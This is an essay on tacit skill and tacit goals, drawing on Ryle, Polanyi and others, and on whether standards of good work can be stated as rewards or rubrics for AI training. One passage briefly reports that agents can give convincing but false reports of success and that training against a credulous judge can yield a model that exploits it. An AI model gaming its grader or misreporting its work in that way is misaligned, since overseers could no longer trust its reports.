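# Tacit skill and tacit goals: whether success in valued work can be stated for an AI system

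## What is the difference between not knowing how to say it and not knowing how to say what you want?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses without having put it into words. The usual examples are skills. A swimmer stays afloat and a native speaker forms grammatical sentences, but neither can say quite how. A person may also do good work without being able to say what makes it good, which is a different inability. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because a machine that learns its own way of doing a job still needs a test of whether the result is good.

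A cyclist cannot say how a rider keeps balance, but can easily say that success means staying up and getting there, and any bystander could check it. An editor who improves a limp paragraph by moving one sentence, cutting two others and changing a verb may have little to say about how they did it or what makes the paragraph good now. "It reads better" is true, but it would not help a stranger improve the next paragraph.

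The execution of a piece of work is the way someone does it. Its goal, or standard of success, is whatever makes the finished piece count as good, whether or not anyone has written that down. Either can be hard to state while the other is easy. Someone cooking from a printed recipe can recite every step yet be unable to say what makes the stew good. A schoolchild doing long division can state both, because the steps are in the textbook and the answer is right if the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the original number.

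### Knowing how, knowing that, and the tacit

Much of the vocabulary for execution comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) complained that philosophers had neglected a distinction everyone else finds familiar, between knowing that a statement is true (know-that) and being able to do something well (know-how). Ryle's opponents, whom he called intellectualists, held that acting intelligently comes down to having the right truths in mind.

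Ryle's counterexample to intellectualism is a chess lesson. A clever player tells a stupid one every rule, tactical maxim and wrinkle he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all, can recite them on demand, and may still play badly. The intellectualist can reply that the pupil knows the maxims only by rote, and would make the right move if he seriously considered the relevant one when he needed it. Ryle answers that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the maxim at that moment. If by luck he did, he might not see that it fitted the position or how to follow it. Applying a maxim is itself something one can do well or badly, and a further maxim about how to apply the first would also have to be applied well. Ryle also allows that someone might know enough general truths about cooking or driving to teach them well and still be hopeless in practice, and that a clever cook may never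 have considered any such truths.

Both of Ryle's players know their goal, though. The rules of chess define checkmate in a sentence or two, and the weak player can recite that definition as accurately as the strong one. The example is good evidence that a list of statements does not amount to skilled execution, but it leaves open whether such a list can capture success in work that has no equivalent of checkmate.

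Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, popularized the word "tacit". His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". As a definition, this is thin. *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020), a draft entry for a collection on implicit knowledge, points out that the phrase defines the tacit only negatively, as whatever a person cannot tell, so the definition depends on what counts as telling.

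Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, "and yet go on cycling or swimming merrily". He explained this by the rider's attention, which is on the ride and not on the small movements that keep it going. Polanyi granted that motion studies identify some of those movements and that it may be possible to discover how we balance, but his point was that people could ride before anyone had discovered it. "Tacit" therefore describes how a particular person holds a piece of knowledge. Whether that person or an investigator could eventually put it into words is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

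Even when the words turn up, they may be of no use to the person with the skill. In a later paper, Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, wrote out the rule for staying upright. A rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, with a radius *r* that grows with the square of the speed *v* and shrinks as the tilt increases:

r ∝ v² / α

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer a curve four times as wide at twice the speed, and half as wide at twice the tilt. This rule correctly describes part of how to ride, but nobody learns to ride from it. A beginner who had memorised it would be like Ryle's chess pupil, able to recite the rule but not to apply it.

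### Polanyi's paradox

Economists ran into the same fact as an obstacle to automation. In a 2014 paper about which jobs computers had replaced and which they had not, the MIT economist David Autor named it "Polanyi's paradox". To program a computer in the traditional way, somebody has to write down every step of the procedure, leaving nothing to common sense. People could do this for much clerical work and repetitive production, and machines took over much of that work as computing became cheap. Other tasks were harder to automate because the people who did them could not supply the rules. Autor found these tasks at both ends of the pay scale. Some were abstract tasks that call for problem-solving, intuition, creativity or persuasion. Others were manual tasks, such as cleaning, that need visual recognition and quick adjustment to a changing scene. As a result, well-paid and badly paid work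 grew while work in the middle shrank.

Autor's paradox is about execution. On this account, nobody could write down how to do the task. The goal of many of these tasks is easy to state. The floor should be clean, or the car should arrive without hitting anything. Some other tasks, especially creative work, may also lack a goal that anyone could state, but the paradox does not depend on that, because a programmer who needed the steps and could not get them was stuck even when the goal was clear.

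With machine learning, a system can work out a procedure from examples or from its own repeated attempts, so the programmer no longer has to write the steps. A system that improves through its own attempts still needs a success signal that indicates, during training or search, how well each attempt did. The need to be explicit has therefore partly moved from the procedure to the goal.

### How an AI system gets an objective

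An AI system's objective is what it is meant to achieve, and a specification states that objective explicitly, in code or in words. Language models, the systems behind current chatbots and software agents, are often trained toward an objective by reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, the response receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the model is good at whatever earns a high score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the central difficulty as deciding what to reward and by how much.

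The simplest source of a score is a program, which can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run tests on code. A sound check needs no interpretation, but it may not cover everything that matters. The same paper notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and a matching answer settles none of these. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that program-checked rewards fail for "the vast majority of real-world tasks". One reason, according to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), is that an open-ended request may have many valid answers, each of which meets some parts of the request and not others.

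A rubric is the common substitute. It is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, by which a person or a model scores a piece of work. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the arithmetic. If criterion *k* has weight *w_k* and the work earns a score *s_k* on it, the reward is the weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Suppose the editor's rubric gives 5 points for keeping the facts of the original, 3 for staying under 120 words and 2 for putting the main claim first. A paragraph that does the first two but buries its main claim scores 8 out of 10. A paragraph could also score 10 and be dull. In that case the rubric is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the standard of success, and a paragraph's score may not match how well it meets that standard.

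Rubrics for professional work run much longer than three lines. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,464 rubric criteria with human verdicts across 24 investment-banking tasks, about a hundred per task, and measured how well automatic judges reproduced the verdicts. Their own judge, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, reached an F1 score of 0.864. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it catches, and 1 is perfect. So even with written criteria, the judge sometimes applied them wrongly. This looks like Ryle's chess pupil again, though some of the errors may have a simpler cause. As *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) explains, the evidence on a long task is scattered across the agent's final answer, the files it changed and the record of its steps, and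 a judge can fail to look in the right place. That paper calls such tasks "semi-verifiable", since a program can check some requirements while others need judgment. It also warns that a judge that takes an agent's claims at face value will reward convincing but false reports of success, and that training against such a judge can produce a model that exploits it.

Written instructions are a looser form of specification. They include the request a user types and, more generally, a constitution, which is a document of principles meant to hold for every request. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same sort of object at different levels of generality, with the constitution setting out what matters before any request has come in and the rubric doing so for a particular request. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses both. In one of its prompts, a model receives the complete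 constitution of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, with a question and several candidate responses, and must choose the best response by those principles. In another, a model grades responses item by item against a rubric derived from that constitution and other sources, with an adjustable weight on each item.

In the remaining method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, nobody has to write the standard down. Engineers collect human judgments, such as which of two answers people prefer, and train a separate model to predict them. Its predictions serve as the reward. Shan and Shao consider it a drawback that the score is one opaque number, which makes it hard to see why one response did well and another badly.

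Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, give the example of predicting whether an academic paper will be well cited. They call the reproducibility of its experiments verifiable, because a program can check it. They call comparison with appropriate baselines articulable, because words can convey the criterion to a competent judge, whether a reader or a model. Their candidate for the tacit part is elegant presentation, and for that they use a model that learns directly from papers and how they fared. They use "tacit" for qualities that people agree on but struggle to articulate, such as what makes a story gripping. This applies Polanyi's word to the goal rather than to a skill like riding a bicycle.

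### Naming, recognising and stating

People can know what they want to different degrees. They can name a goal if they have a word for it, such as "clear", "elegant" or "fair". They can recognise it if they can tell success from failure. They can state it if they can give the conditions that make something a success. The cyclist can do all three. The editor has the word "good" and can pick the better of two drafts, probably quickly and confidently, but gets stuck trying to state the conditions that make a draft good.

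Leibniz drew nearly the same distinctions in his 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas*. He calls a concept obscure if it does not let us recognise the thing, as with a half-remembered flower. Knowledge that does let us recognise it is clear, and clear knowledge is distinct if we can explain the marks we go by and confused if we cannot. A passage of his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, quoted in *How the Rationalists Construe "Clear and Distinct Ideas"*, describes people who have no doubt whether a poem or picture is done well, because it has "a certain something, I know not what", that satisfies or offends them. The editor's knowledge of a good paragraph is clear and confused in Leibniz's sense.

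The grades are not strictly ordered. Someone can state that a diamond is carbon atoms in a particular crystal lattice but be unable to tell one from cut glass. A goal can also be partly stated. The editor can say that the paragraph must be grammatical and keep the facts, but has trouble stating the other requirements. How much is left unstated may differ a good deal from one kind of work to another.

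Methods of giving an AI system its objective differ in how explicit people must be about the goal. Someone must state it in code for a checking program, or in words for a rubric or constitution. A model that learns from human judgments needs only people who recognise success when they see it. If people can name the goal but can't recognise success, none of these methods is much use.

The editor might be unable to say what they want for several reasons. Perhaps the conditions exist and nobody has written them out, as nobody had written out the cyclist's curve until someone studied it. Perhaps no list of conditions, however long, would pick out the good paragraphs. Or perhaps the next editor would choose the other draft, and there is no common standard to state. A developer who has to give a machine its objective would need to respond differently to each case. Which of these explanations holds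 for the work people value? Is its standard of success tacit, as the cyclist's balance is, or only unwritten, and how much of it could an AI system be given in words?

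## Were Polanyi's examples about performing, or also about judging?

Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge go beyond bodily skills. In his main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he used the phrase "tacit knowledge" only twice, according to the Polish study *Kłopoty z wiedzą niejawną* ("Troubles with Tacit Knowledge"), once for a person's grasp of what a text means and once for a scientist's grasp of what science is. Outside philosophy, however, he is best known for his example of the bicycle, which encourages the view that he wrote mainly about how people perform. Malik (2021), in an article called *Tacit Knowing*, opens with sport and piano playing as the familiar cases and observes that most articles on the subject emphasise expertise. If Polanyi had written only about skills like these, his work would bear on execution and have little to do with the standard of success.

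### Performing and recognising

The 1962 paper on tacit knowing has the longest list of examples. Polanyi began with cycling and swimming and later added skiing, rowing and batting, all of them performances. He then turned to other forms of tacit knowing, and said that university laboratories and hospitals teach most of them. Students there learn to identify things by their characteristic appearance. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist needs many years of practice to classify new specimens of insects expertly. In the 1966 paper, Polanyi added that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

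Everyone has this ability with faces. We can recognise someone we know at a glance, yet almost any description of them would also fit millions of other people. Polanyi described how the British police built up a likeness from a witness's memory. The witness chose the closest matches from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the composite picture was still only one clue among others. A photograph may not be enough either. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a man called Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only from a film of him walking about. A witness who cannot identify someone from a photograph may still pick them out at an identification parade.

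Some of Polanyi's examples involve both performing and judging. In medical percussion, a doctor taps the patient's body and judges what lies beneath from the feel and the sound. Both the tapping and the judging take training, and the doctor then has to interpret the result alongside other tests. A 1952 lecture by Polanyi, which the Polanyi Society (2024) has posted as *Two Kinds of Awareness*, also describes railwaymen who test a carriage's axles by striking them with a hammer. Using a probe to explore a cavity could count as either performing or judging, since a person has to handle the probe skilfully but does so to find something out.

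### Focal and subsidiary awareness

Polanyi thought that performing and recognising had the same structure, which he explained in the lecture with the example of a hammer. Someone driving in a nail watches the nail. They also feel the handle against their palm and fingers, and they use those feelings to guide the next stroke without focusing on them. When the hammer comes down, it seems to them that its head has hit the nail, although only the handle touches them. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail *focal* and the awareness of the feelings in the hand *subsidiary*. We rely on our subsidiary awareness of some things to attend to others.

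The same description fits a face. We attend to the person, or to their mood, and rely on features that we could not list. Sorted this way, Polanyi's examples look like this:

| Example | What the person attends to | What the person relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Riding along | Small movements that keep the balance |
| Driving in a nail | The nail | Feelings in the palm and fingers |
| Finding the way with a stick | The things the stick touches | Jerks against the hand |
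| Percussion | The state of the patient's body | Sounds and sensations from the tap |
| Diagnosis | The disease | Signs, many of them unlisted |
| Recognising a face | The person | Features and how they fit together |

Polanyi calls awareness subsidiary because of how a person uses it, and it can range from intense to unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, while people in one experiment learned to stop an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch so slight that they could not feel it.

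He also held that a person can't be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. When he tried to teach his son to tie a bow tie, he found that it took four operations, and he showed them one at a time, pausing after each. After a few demonstrations he could no longer tie it himself. He got the knack back only by forcing himself to forget the parts and think of tying the bow. Language works similarly. Polanyi received letters in several languages, and after reading one at breakfast he sometimes knew exactly what it meant but had to look again to see which language it was in before passing it to his son, who read only English.

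A skilled person may be unable to explain a skill for two different reasons. The cyclist may not know what the particulars are. Polanyi did know the four operations of tying a bow tie and could have written them on a card, but he could not attend to them and tie the bow smoothly at the same time. In the lecture he called such particulars "logically unspecifiable", meaning that a person cannot focus on them while relying on them. Despite the label, the card would still be accurate, and someone who was not tying a bow tie could easily read it.

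Polanyi found experimental support in work by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon began to anticipate the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not correctly say which syllables led to a shock. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. The experiment is good evidence that people can tell cases apart without knowing how. But the knowledge was tacit only for the subjects, because the experimenters had the list of shock syllables all along.

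In a skilled performance the aim is focal, meaning that the performer attends to it. Polanyi wrote that people can state the things they know by attending to them, and are uncertain or ignorant only about what they rely on. His account of tools also assumes a known aim, since nobody can identify a thing as a tool without knowing what it is for. A sentence from *Personal Knowledge*, reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), describes a skilful performer as reaching an aim by following rules "not known as such to the person following them". The cyclist, the carpenter and the man with the bow tie do not know the rules as such, but they can all name their aim and can usually say what would count as achieving it.

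### Naming and pointing

People can sometimes name what they attend to without being able to say much about it. A doctor, for example, can recognise measles and name it but cannot fully state how they recognise it. They can list a few signs, and a textbook can list more, but a student who has memorised all of them may still miss the next case.

I think this is mostly tacit execution again, though it looks like a tacit goal. The signs are part of how the doctor diagnoses. The diagnosis is correct if the patient has measles, and a laboratory test may be able to settle that without relying on the doctor's eye. Polanyi insisted that a doctor diagnoses the presence of a disease, not its appearance. Similarly, the witness's identification is right if the man in the film is Gold. In both cases the judgment must match a fact, and a person who cannot explain the judgment can still say what would make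 it wrong.

A teacher who cannot explain a word can point to an instance and say "that's one", which philosophers call an ostensive definition. Polanyi thought that all definitions of words for things in the world must rely on pointing in the end, and that pointing conceals a gap, because an instance has many features and the learner has to work out which of them matter. A learner who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to tell them, and Polanyi says that this is the sense in which we know things we cannot tell. He gives the same answer to the objection that people plainly do teach skills and diagnosis, so the knowledge must be tellable. The pupil gains the knowledge but is no better able to tell it than the teacher was. *Personal Knowledge*, in a passage quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, extends the point to apprentices, who by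 watching and copying pick up rules that the master does not know explicitly.

The gap matters more when the teacher is pointing at quality. If an editor holds up a good paragraph and says "like that", the pupil can't tell whether to copy its length, its plainness, its order or its jokes. A second and third example would rule out some wrong guesses but not all of them, and, unlike with measles, nobody can look up whether the pupil has guessed right.

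Polanyi had a general argument for why pointing is unavoidable. Every man differs from every other in every particular, so no single feature can make them all men. Listing characteristic features does not help, because each of these also varies from one man to the next. He concluded that people form such concepts by tacit integration, and that what they attend to when they think of a general concept is vague and "almost empty". If he is right, people may have a goal in focus and still have little to say about it. "Good paragraph" could be such a goal, with plenty of instances but no content that can be stated.

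But the same argument would rule out a definition of checkmate. Checkmates differ in which pieces are left and where they stand, yet one definition covers them all. Polanyi himself gave another counterexample a few pages later. Steam engines vary endlessly in size, material and other ways, yet a description of the principles on which they work would let a court decide whether an object is a steam engine, even a damaged one. So a class whose members differ in every particular can still have a usable definition, at least when the members share a way of working. The argument doesn't show whether good paragraphs share anything like that.

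### Connoisseurship

Polanyi came closest to discussing standards of quality when he wrote about connoisseurship, which has its own section in the chapter on skills in *Personal Knowledge*. The chapter grew out of his Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen in 1951 and 1952, and he remarked that large parts of the lectures went into the book unchanged (quoted in Mullins, 2016, *An Introduction to Michael Polanyi's Gifford Lectures*). In the lecture "Skills and Connoisseurship", also published separately in 1952, he treated the two abilities as a single domain of "inarticulate performances". Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, quotes what he says there about accrediting such performances, that is, accepting them as correct. Polanyi holds that nobody can do this by checking them against a fixed formal framework, and that the justification has to come largely or entirely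 from a personal act of the judge's own mind.

This is a strong claim about the standard of success, and it is too strong to cover everything he put in the domain, since anyone can tell whether someone can ride a bicycle by watching whether they fall off. Where it might hold depends on what a connoisseur is judging. *Connoisseurship* distinguishes connoisseurs of authenticity from connoisseurs of value, and asks whether there could be a value-connoisseur of postage stamps. Someone who can tell a forged stamp from a real one is in the doctor's position, because where the stamp was printed is a fact whatever the expert thinks. Someone who judges how fine a stamp is has no such fact to be right about, or at least none that anyone can check separately.

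Nearly all of Polanyi's recognition examples in 1962, such as diseases, insects, faces and moods, are of the authenticity type, where the task is to tell what a thing is. He discussed judgments of value more briefly. He grouped the criticism of art and literature with diagnosis and taxonomy, as ways of analysing a characteristic appearance, and said that criticism educates and deepens our understanding of a work. He also wrote that scientists can tell good problems from bad ones and can sense that they are getting closer to a solution, an ability he elsewhere connected with a paradox in Plato's *Meno*. A good problem is one that we can solve and whose solution would be worth the effort, and a scientist has to judge both before knowing the solution. Judging problems is much closer to the editor's situation than riding a bicycle is.

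### Would writing out the rules destroy an art?

Polanyi's best-known claim about art follows a list of attempts to make tacit knowledge explicit, including motion studies of skills, catalogues of typical features, directions for carrying out a test, and grammar. Complete rules would have to specify every particular a person relies on and how the particulars combine into a whole. He wrote that doing this would turn all arts into "mathematically prescribed operations" and so destroy them as works of art. In his view, the analysis of an art can be very revealing, but only if it stays incomplete. It should aim at maxims, and applying a maxim is itself an art.

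This is a weak argument that the rules cannot exist, since an unwelcome result may still be possible. It is also mostly about execution, because it concerns the operations an artist performs. A complete test for good sonnets would not specify how to write one, just as chess has a complete test for winning and remains hard to play.

A defender of Polanyi could reply that a complete test would give you a procedure after all, because you could run it on every possible hundred-word text and keep those that pass. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, such texts, so no one could ever finish, but in principle the search would need no artistry. I think the reply is correct, and it shows that fully stating the standard would be more radical than it first seems. It does not show that the standard can't be stated, and the search would look nothing like what a poet does.

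Polanyi's reasons for expecting the rules to stay incomplete bear differently on the standard. One is that attending to the particulars paralyses the performance. That limits what a performer can do while performing, but a bystander can still write a description and a critic can still read it. Reading it may not confer the skill, as with the cyclist's formula, though it can be a start. A learner who has never seen a car can memorise a driving manual, find the parts from the pictures, sit at the wheel and try the instructions, and only then does the text gradually turn into an ability to drive.

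Another reason, familiar from Ryle's chess pupil, is that any rule needs someone to apply it. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". This seems right to me, but it holds for every statement, including the definition of checkmate and the patent on the steam engine, so it can't explain why standards in art would be harder to state than standards in chess. It does imply that a written standard works only as well as its reader can apply it. "Put the main claim first" is a useful instruction to someone who can tell which claim is the main one. The criteria that Spangher and colleagues call articulable depend on a competent judge in the same way.

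The remaining reason is that some of the clues may be impossible to identify. If the editor relies on clues that nobody could ever list, a complete list of what makes a paragraph good may be impossible too. Malik uses Georg Hans Neuweg's distinction between weak and strong concepts of tacit knowing. On the weak concept, the person who has the knowledge cannot make it explicit but an observer can, as a physicist can with cycling. On the strong concept, nobody can under any circumstances. Malik reads Polanyi as holding the strong view, yet most of Polanyi's clearest cases are weak ones. Investigators knew the shock syllables, instruments picked up the twitches, and Polanyi himself counted the steps of the bow tie and wrote out the cyclist's formula. Face recognition took longer to formalize, and the police file of 550 slides was a serious attempt that fell short. Software now matches faces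 by computing numbers from an image, so a formal procedure does exist, though not one that a witness could put into words.

Polanyi's best example of a standard that is hard to state comes from science. He reported that all attempts to write strict rules for deriving general laws from individual observations had failed, and in 1966 he wrote that there were also no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. Those would be rules for judging finished work, and able people had tried to write them. The failures are evidence that such a standard is very hard to state, but not that it is impossible. Scientists can at least use later experiments to correct a bad verdict. For art and literature, Polanyi offered no comparable record of attempts, only the analogy with recognising a face.

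## Did Ryle think the standards of good work could be stated?

Polanyi offered only an analogy for art and literature, but Ryle took his examples from that part of life. He wrote about people who make jokes, design dresses, behave tactfully or write good prose, and it is hard to see how anyone would state the test of success in these activities. Ryle counted both doing such work and telling good work from bad as know-how, rather than treating the standard of success as know-that.

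### Satisfying criteria and applying them

Ryle (1949) argued in *The Concept of Mind*, whose second chapter expands the 1946 paper, that when we say people know how to fish or argue, we mean more than that they tend to do it well. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but we do not call either intelligent. Both satisfy criteria, whereas a skilled person also applies them, which for Ryle meant being ready to notice and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to learn from other people's examples.

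An army recruit is taught by both drill and training. Drill teaches him to slope arms (rest his rifle on his shoulder) by making him repeat the motions until he can do them without thinking. So far he resembles the seal. To shoot well or read a map he needs training, which develops his own judgment. Unlike the seal, Ryle wrote in 1946, the recruit "becomes a judge of his own performance", because he learns what mistakes are and how to avoid or correct them, so on this account grasping the standard is part of the skill.

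The same knowledge lets people judge each other's work. Someone who can tie a clove hitch uses that ability both to tie one and to spot a clumsy attempt or work out what went wrong in a faulty knot. Ryle held that performer and spectator use the same criteria. He allowed that a critic needs less ability than the performer, since "it does not take genius to recognise genius", but he thought the critic must have some mastery of the craft. This seems too strict. A diner who has never cooked can tell that the soup is burnt, and people who could not write a story can tell when one bores them.

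The wit is Ryle's clearest case of a person who judges well and cannot explain how. A witty man can make good jokes and detect bad ones, but he cannot state the rules he uses to make them or the standard he uses to judge them. Ryle thought the canons of taste, tactful manners and inventive technique were also unstated, and that people exercised these gifts perfectly well without stating them.

Snowdon (2003), in *Knowing How and Knowing That: A Distinction Reconsidered*, denied that the wit has any know-how. On his view a witty man is simply able to make jokes, much as a strong man can do fifty press-ups without knowing anything that weaker people don't. Being amused isn't an action, so one can't know how to do it. If Snowdon is right, a wit who winces at a bad joke is having a reaction and may have no criterion that anyone could state. That is plausible for the wince, but less so for what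 the wit does next, which may be to move the surprise to the end of the sentence and try again. Ryle took this kind of correction as the mark of applying a criterion.

### Could anyone state the wit's standard?

The wit cannot state his standard, but somebody else might be able to. In 1946 Ryle wrote that someone could always give the reasons for a skilled person's success, "in principle, if not in practice". He held that the person's performance follows "principles, rules, canons, standards or criteria", and that for most purposes it doesn't matter which of these words we use.

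The difference between a rule and a criterion does matter here. A rule guides someone who is doing the work, while a criterion separates good results from bad ones. To explain why a marksman tends to succeed, we describe his breathing and how he allows for wind, and take it for granted that success means hitting the target. For him, Ryle's remark concerns only execution. For a wit, it also concerns the standard, because nobody could explain why his jokes tend to succeed without saying something about what makes a joke funny. So if the remark holds for wits, it must be possible to state at least part of the standard for jokes. Ryle gave the remark little support, though. He called it a tautology that there is method in a clever person's cleverness, but even if it is, it does not follow that anyone could put the method into words.

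Some history supports Ryle. People reasoned well before Aristotle wrote out rules of inference, caught fish before Izaak Walton wrote his seventeenth-century book on angling, and cooked before Mrs Beeton published her Victorian recipes. In each case, somebody extracted the principles from an existing practice. As Ryle put it, "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." These cases are a good reason not to conclude that a standard can't be stated just because nobody has stated it yet.

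Walton and Mrs Beeton wrote instructions. Walton's readers already knew that they wanted to catch a fish, and Mrs Beeton's could tell whether a dish was palatable by eating it. Only Aristotle wrote a test for the finished product, since an argument is valid or invalid regardless of how its author arrived at it. But Aristotle's rules of inference cover only part of what makes an argument good. Ryle himself said that we also judge arguments by whether they are clear, relevant and well organised.

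Ryle's remarks on grammar also suggest that he was thinking mainly of instructions. He noticed that principles drawn from a practice tend to be in the imperative, and that nobody can affirm or deny one of Mrs Beeton's recipes. But a test for finished work can easily be stated in the indicative. For example, "the conclusion follows from the premises" is true of some arguments and false of others.

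Later in the 1946 paper Ryle wrote that experts in mathematics, tactics and literary style cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. This is compatible with the optimistic claim it seems to contradict if what the experts know is a method, which a listener does not acquire by hearing its principles, however accurate they are. Ryle called a maxim a description or "partial definition" of what a person with know-how knows. Mathematics is a surprising item on his list if the claim is about standards, since mathematicians have rather exact standards for a finished proof, though they can't use words to pass on the ability to find proofs.

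*The Concept of Mind* gives a better reason for doubt. Some dispositions always show themselves in much the same way, as when a smoker lights a pipe, but others can take an unlimited variety of forms. Ryle thought we would need an infinite series of if-then statements to spell out everything we convey by calling an animal gregarious. Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking and thinking in a great many situations to convey her particular kind of pride. If "funny" or "well written" is like this, no list of conditions for it will be complete.

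A finite description can sometimes cover an endless variety of cases, as the definition of checkmate does. Ryle did not settle whether "funny" is more like "checkmate" or more like the heroine's pride. But Austen did convey the pride, and a reader who has finished the novel could probably say whether a new scene was in character.

### The regress argument

Ryle's best-known argument against the intellectualists is that their view would make intelligent action impossible. It runs as follows:

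1. Suppose that whenever someone acts intelligently, the act owes its intelligence to an earlier act of considering a suitable rule.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So if someone considers a rule intelligently, that act must owe its intelligence to a still earlier act of considering another rule.
4. The same is true of the earlier act, and so on without end.
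5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compared this to borrowing. If nobody had any money of their own, nobody could get any on loan.

Ryle thought that choosing a rule and fitting it to the case both took intelligence that no rule could supply. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man would be silly if he found himself recalling a cooking recipe. Even when the rule is relevant, it is general, so it "cannot embody specifications to fit every detail" of a situation. A soldier who accepts everything in Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, still has to see what it implies for the battle in front of him.

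Ryle also used a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him an extra statement, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and recites it with the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can add a further statement, that the conclusion follows from the premises and the extra statement together, but this will not help either. The pupil lacks the ability to make the inference, and learning more truths will not give it to him.

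The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's regress argument. Snowdon thinks the regress depends on an assumption the intellectualist need not make. An intellectualist could hold that public actions get their intelligence from earlier private thoughts without holding that the thoughts get theirs in the same way, and then the third step fails. Snowdon still agrees with Ryle that intellectualism is wrong, for the simpler reason that what to do is often obvious to people and they do it without thinking first, yet what they do can still be intelligent or stupid.

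### A rubric and its reader

This weakness matters less if we apply the argument to a written rubric. A chef probably doesn't recite recipes to himself before he cooks, but a judge with a rubric considers a written statement and then acts on it, so we don't need a theory of all intelligent action to ask what else the judge must know.

The first item in the editor's rubric gave 5 points for keeping the facts of the original. An original might say that 34 per cent of tenants, most of them in two districts, had complained by March, and the edited version that about a third of tenants had complained by March. To help the judge decide whether this keeps the facts, the developer might add a note that rounding is fine and that an editor may leave out minor details. The judge must then decide whether the two districts are a minor detail. The developer could add that a detail is minor if the main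 claim does not depend on it, but then the judge must decide what the main claim depends on. Each note settles some cases but introduces a new term that somebody has to know how to apply. Eventually the judge has to see that a criterion fits, as the pupil has to see that the conclusion follows.

The item that sets a limit of 120 words is different, because a program can count the words. Like Ryle's clock, the program satisfies the criteria for correct counting without applying any. Ryle would credit the people who built it and decided, for example, whether a hyphenated word counts as one or two. So a series of explanatory notes can end in a mechanism, but nobody has notes that reduce "keeps the facts" to a count.

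The regress therefore shows that applying a written criterion always takes judgment, not that the criterion is wrong or incomplete. Criteria differ in how much the reader must already know or be able to do. To apply the definition of checkmate, a reader needs to know how the pieces move. To apply "the joke is funny", the reader needs a sense of humour, and Ryle adds that it must be the particular brand of humour to which the joke belongs. That criterion accurately states what the wit is after, but it doesn't help the judge decide whether a joke meets it. A useful measure of how fully a rubric states a standard is how much less skill a judge needs with the rubric than without it.

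### Knowledge that can only be shown

Intellectualism later returned in a form that does not depend on any inner recital. In a 2001 paper called "Knowing How", Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of know-that after all. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their formula. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some relevant way of riding, *w*, such that:

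- Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she thinks of this truth "under a practical mode of presentation".

The practical mode is roughly how a rider, rather than a spectator, thinks of riding. Without this condition, too many people would count as having know-how under the formula. Someone on a riverbank can point to a swimmer and know that what she is doing is a way to swim without knowing how to swim. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, calls this the "sufficiency problem" and argues that practical modes do not adequately solve it.

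Snowdon, who sides with Stanley and Williamson, argues partly from grammar. We say that people know where to put something, when to bow in a ceremony or whom to ask for the key. In each case they know some truth, such as that this is the moment to bow. It would be odd if "how to" were the only exception, and often it clearly isn't one. A person who sees how to force mate in three has realised that certain moves lead to mate.

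Skill could be knowledge of truths even though it is automatic, because people also act automatically on truths they know. When the doorbell rings, you walk to the door because you know where it is, without having to tell yourself so. Stanley's example in *Skill* is a baseball outfielder, who knows when to raise his mitt just as automatically as he knows how to catch the ball. If people can act on a truth without considering it first, a person's know-how can be knowledge of truths without setting off Ryle's regress.

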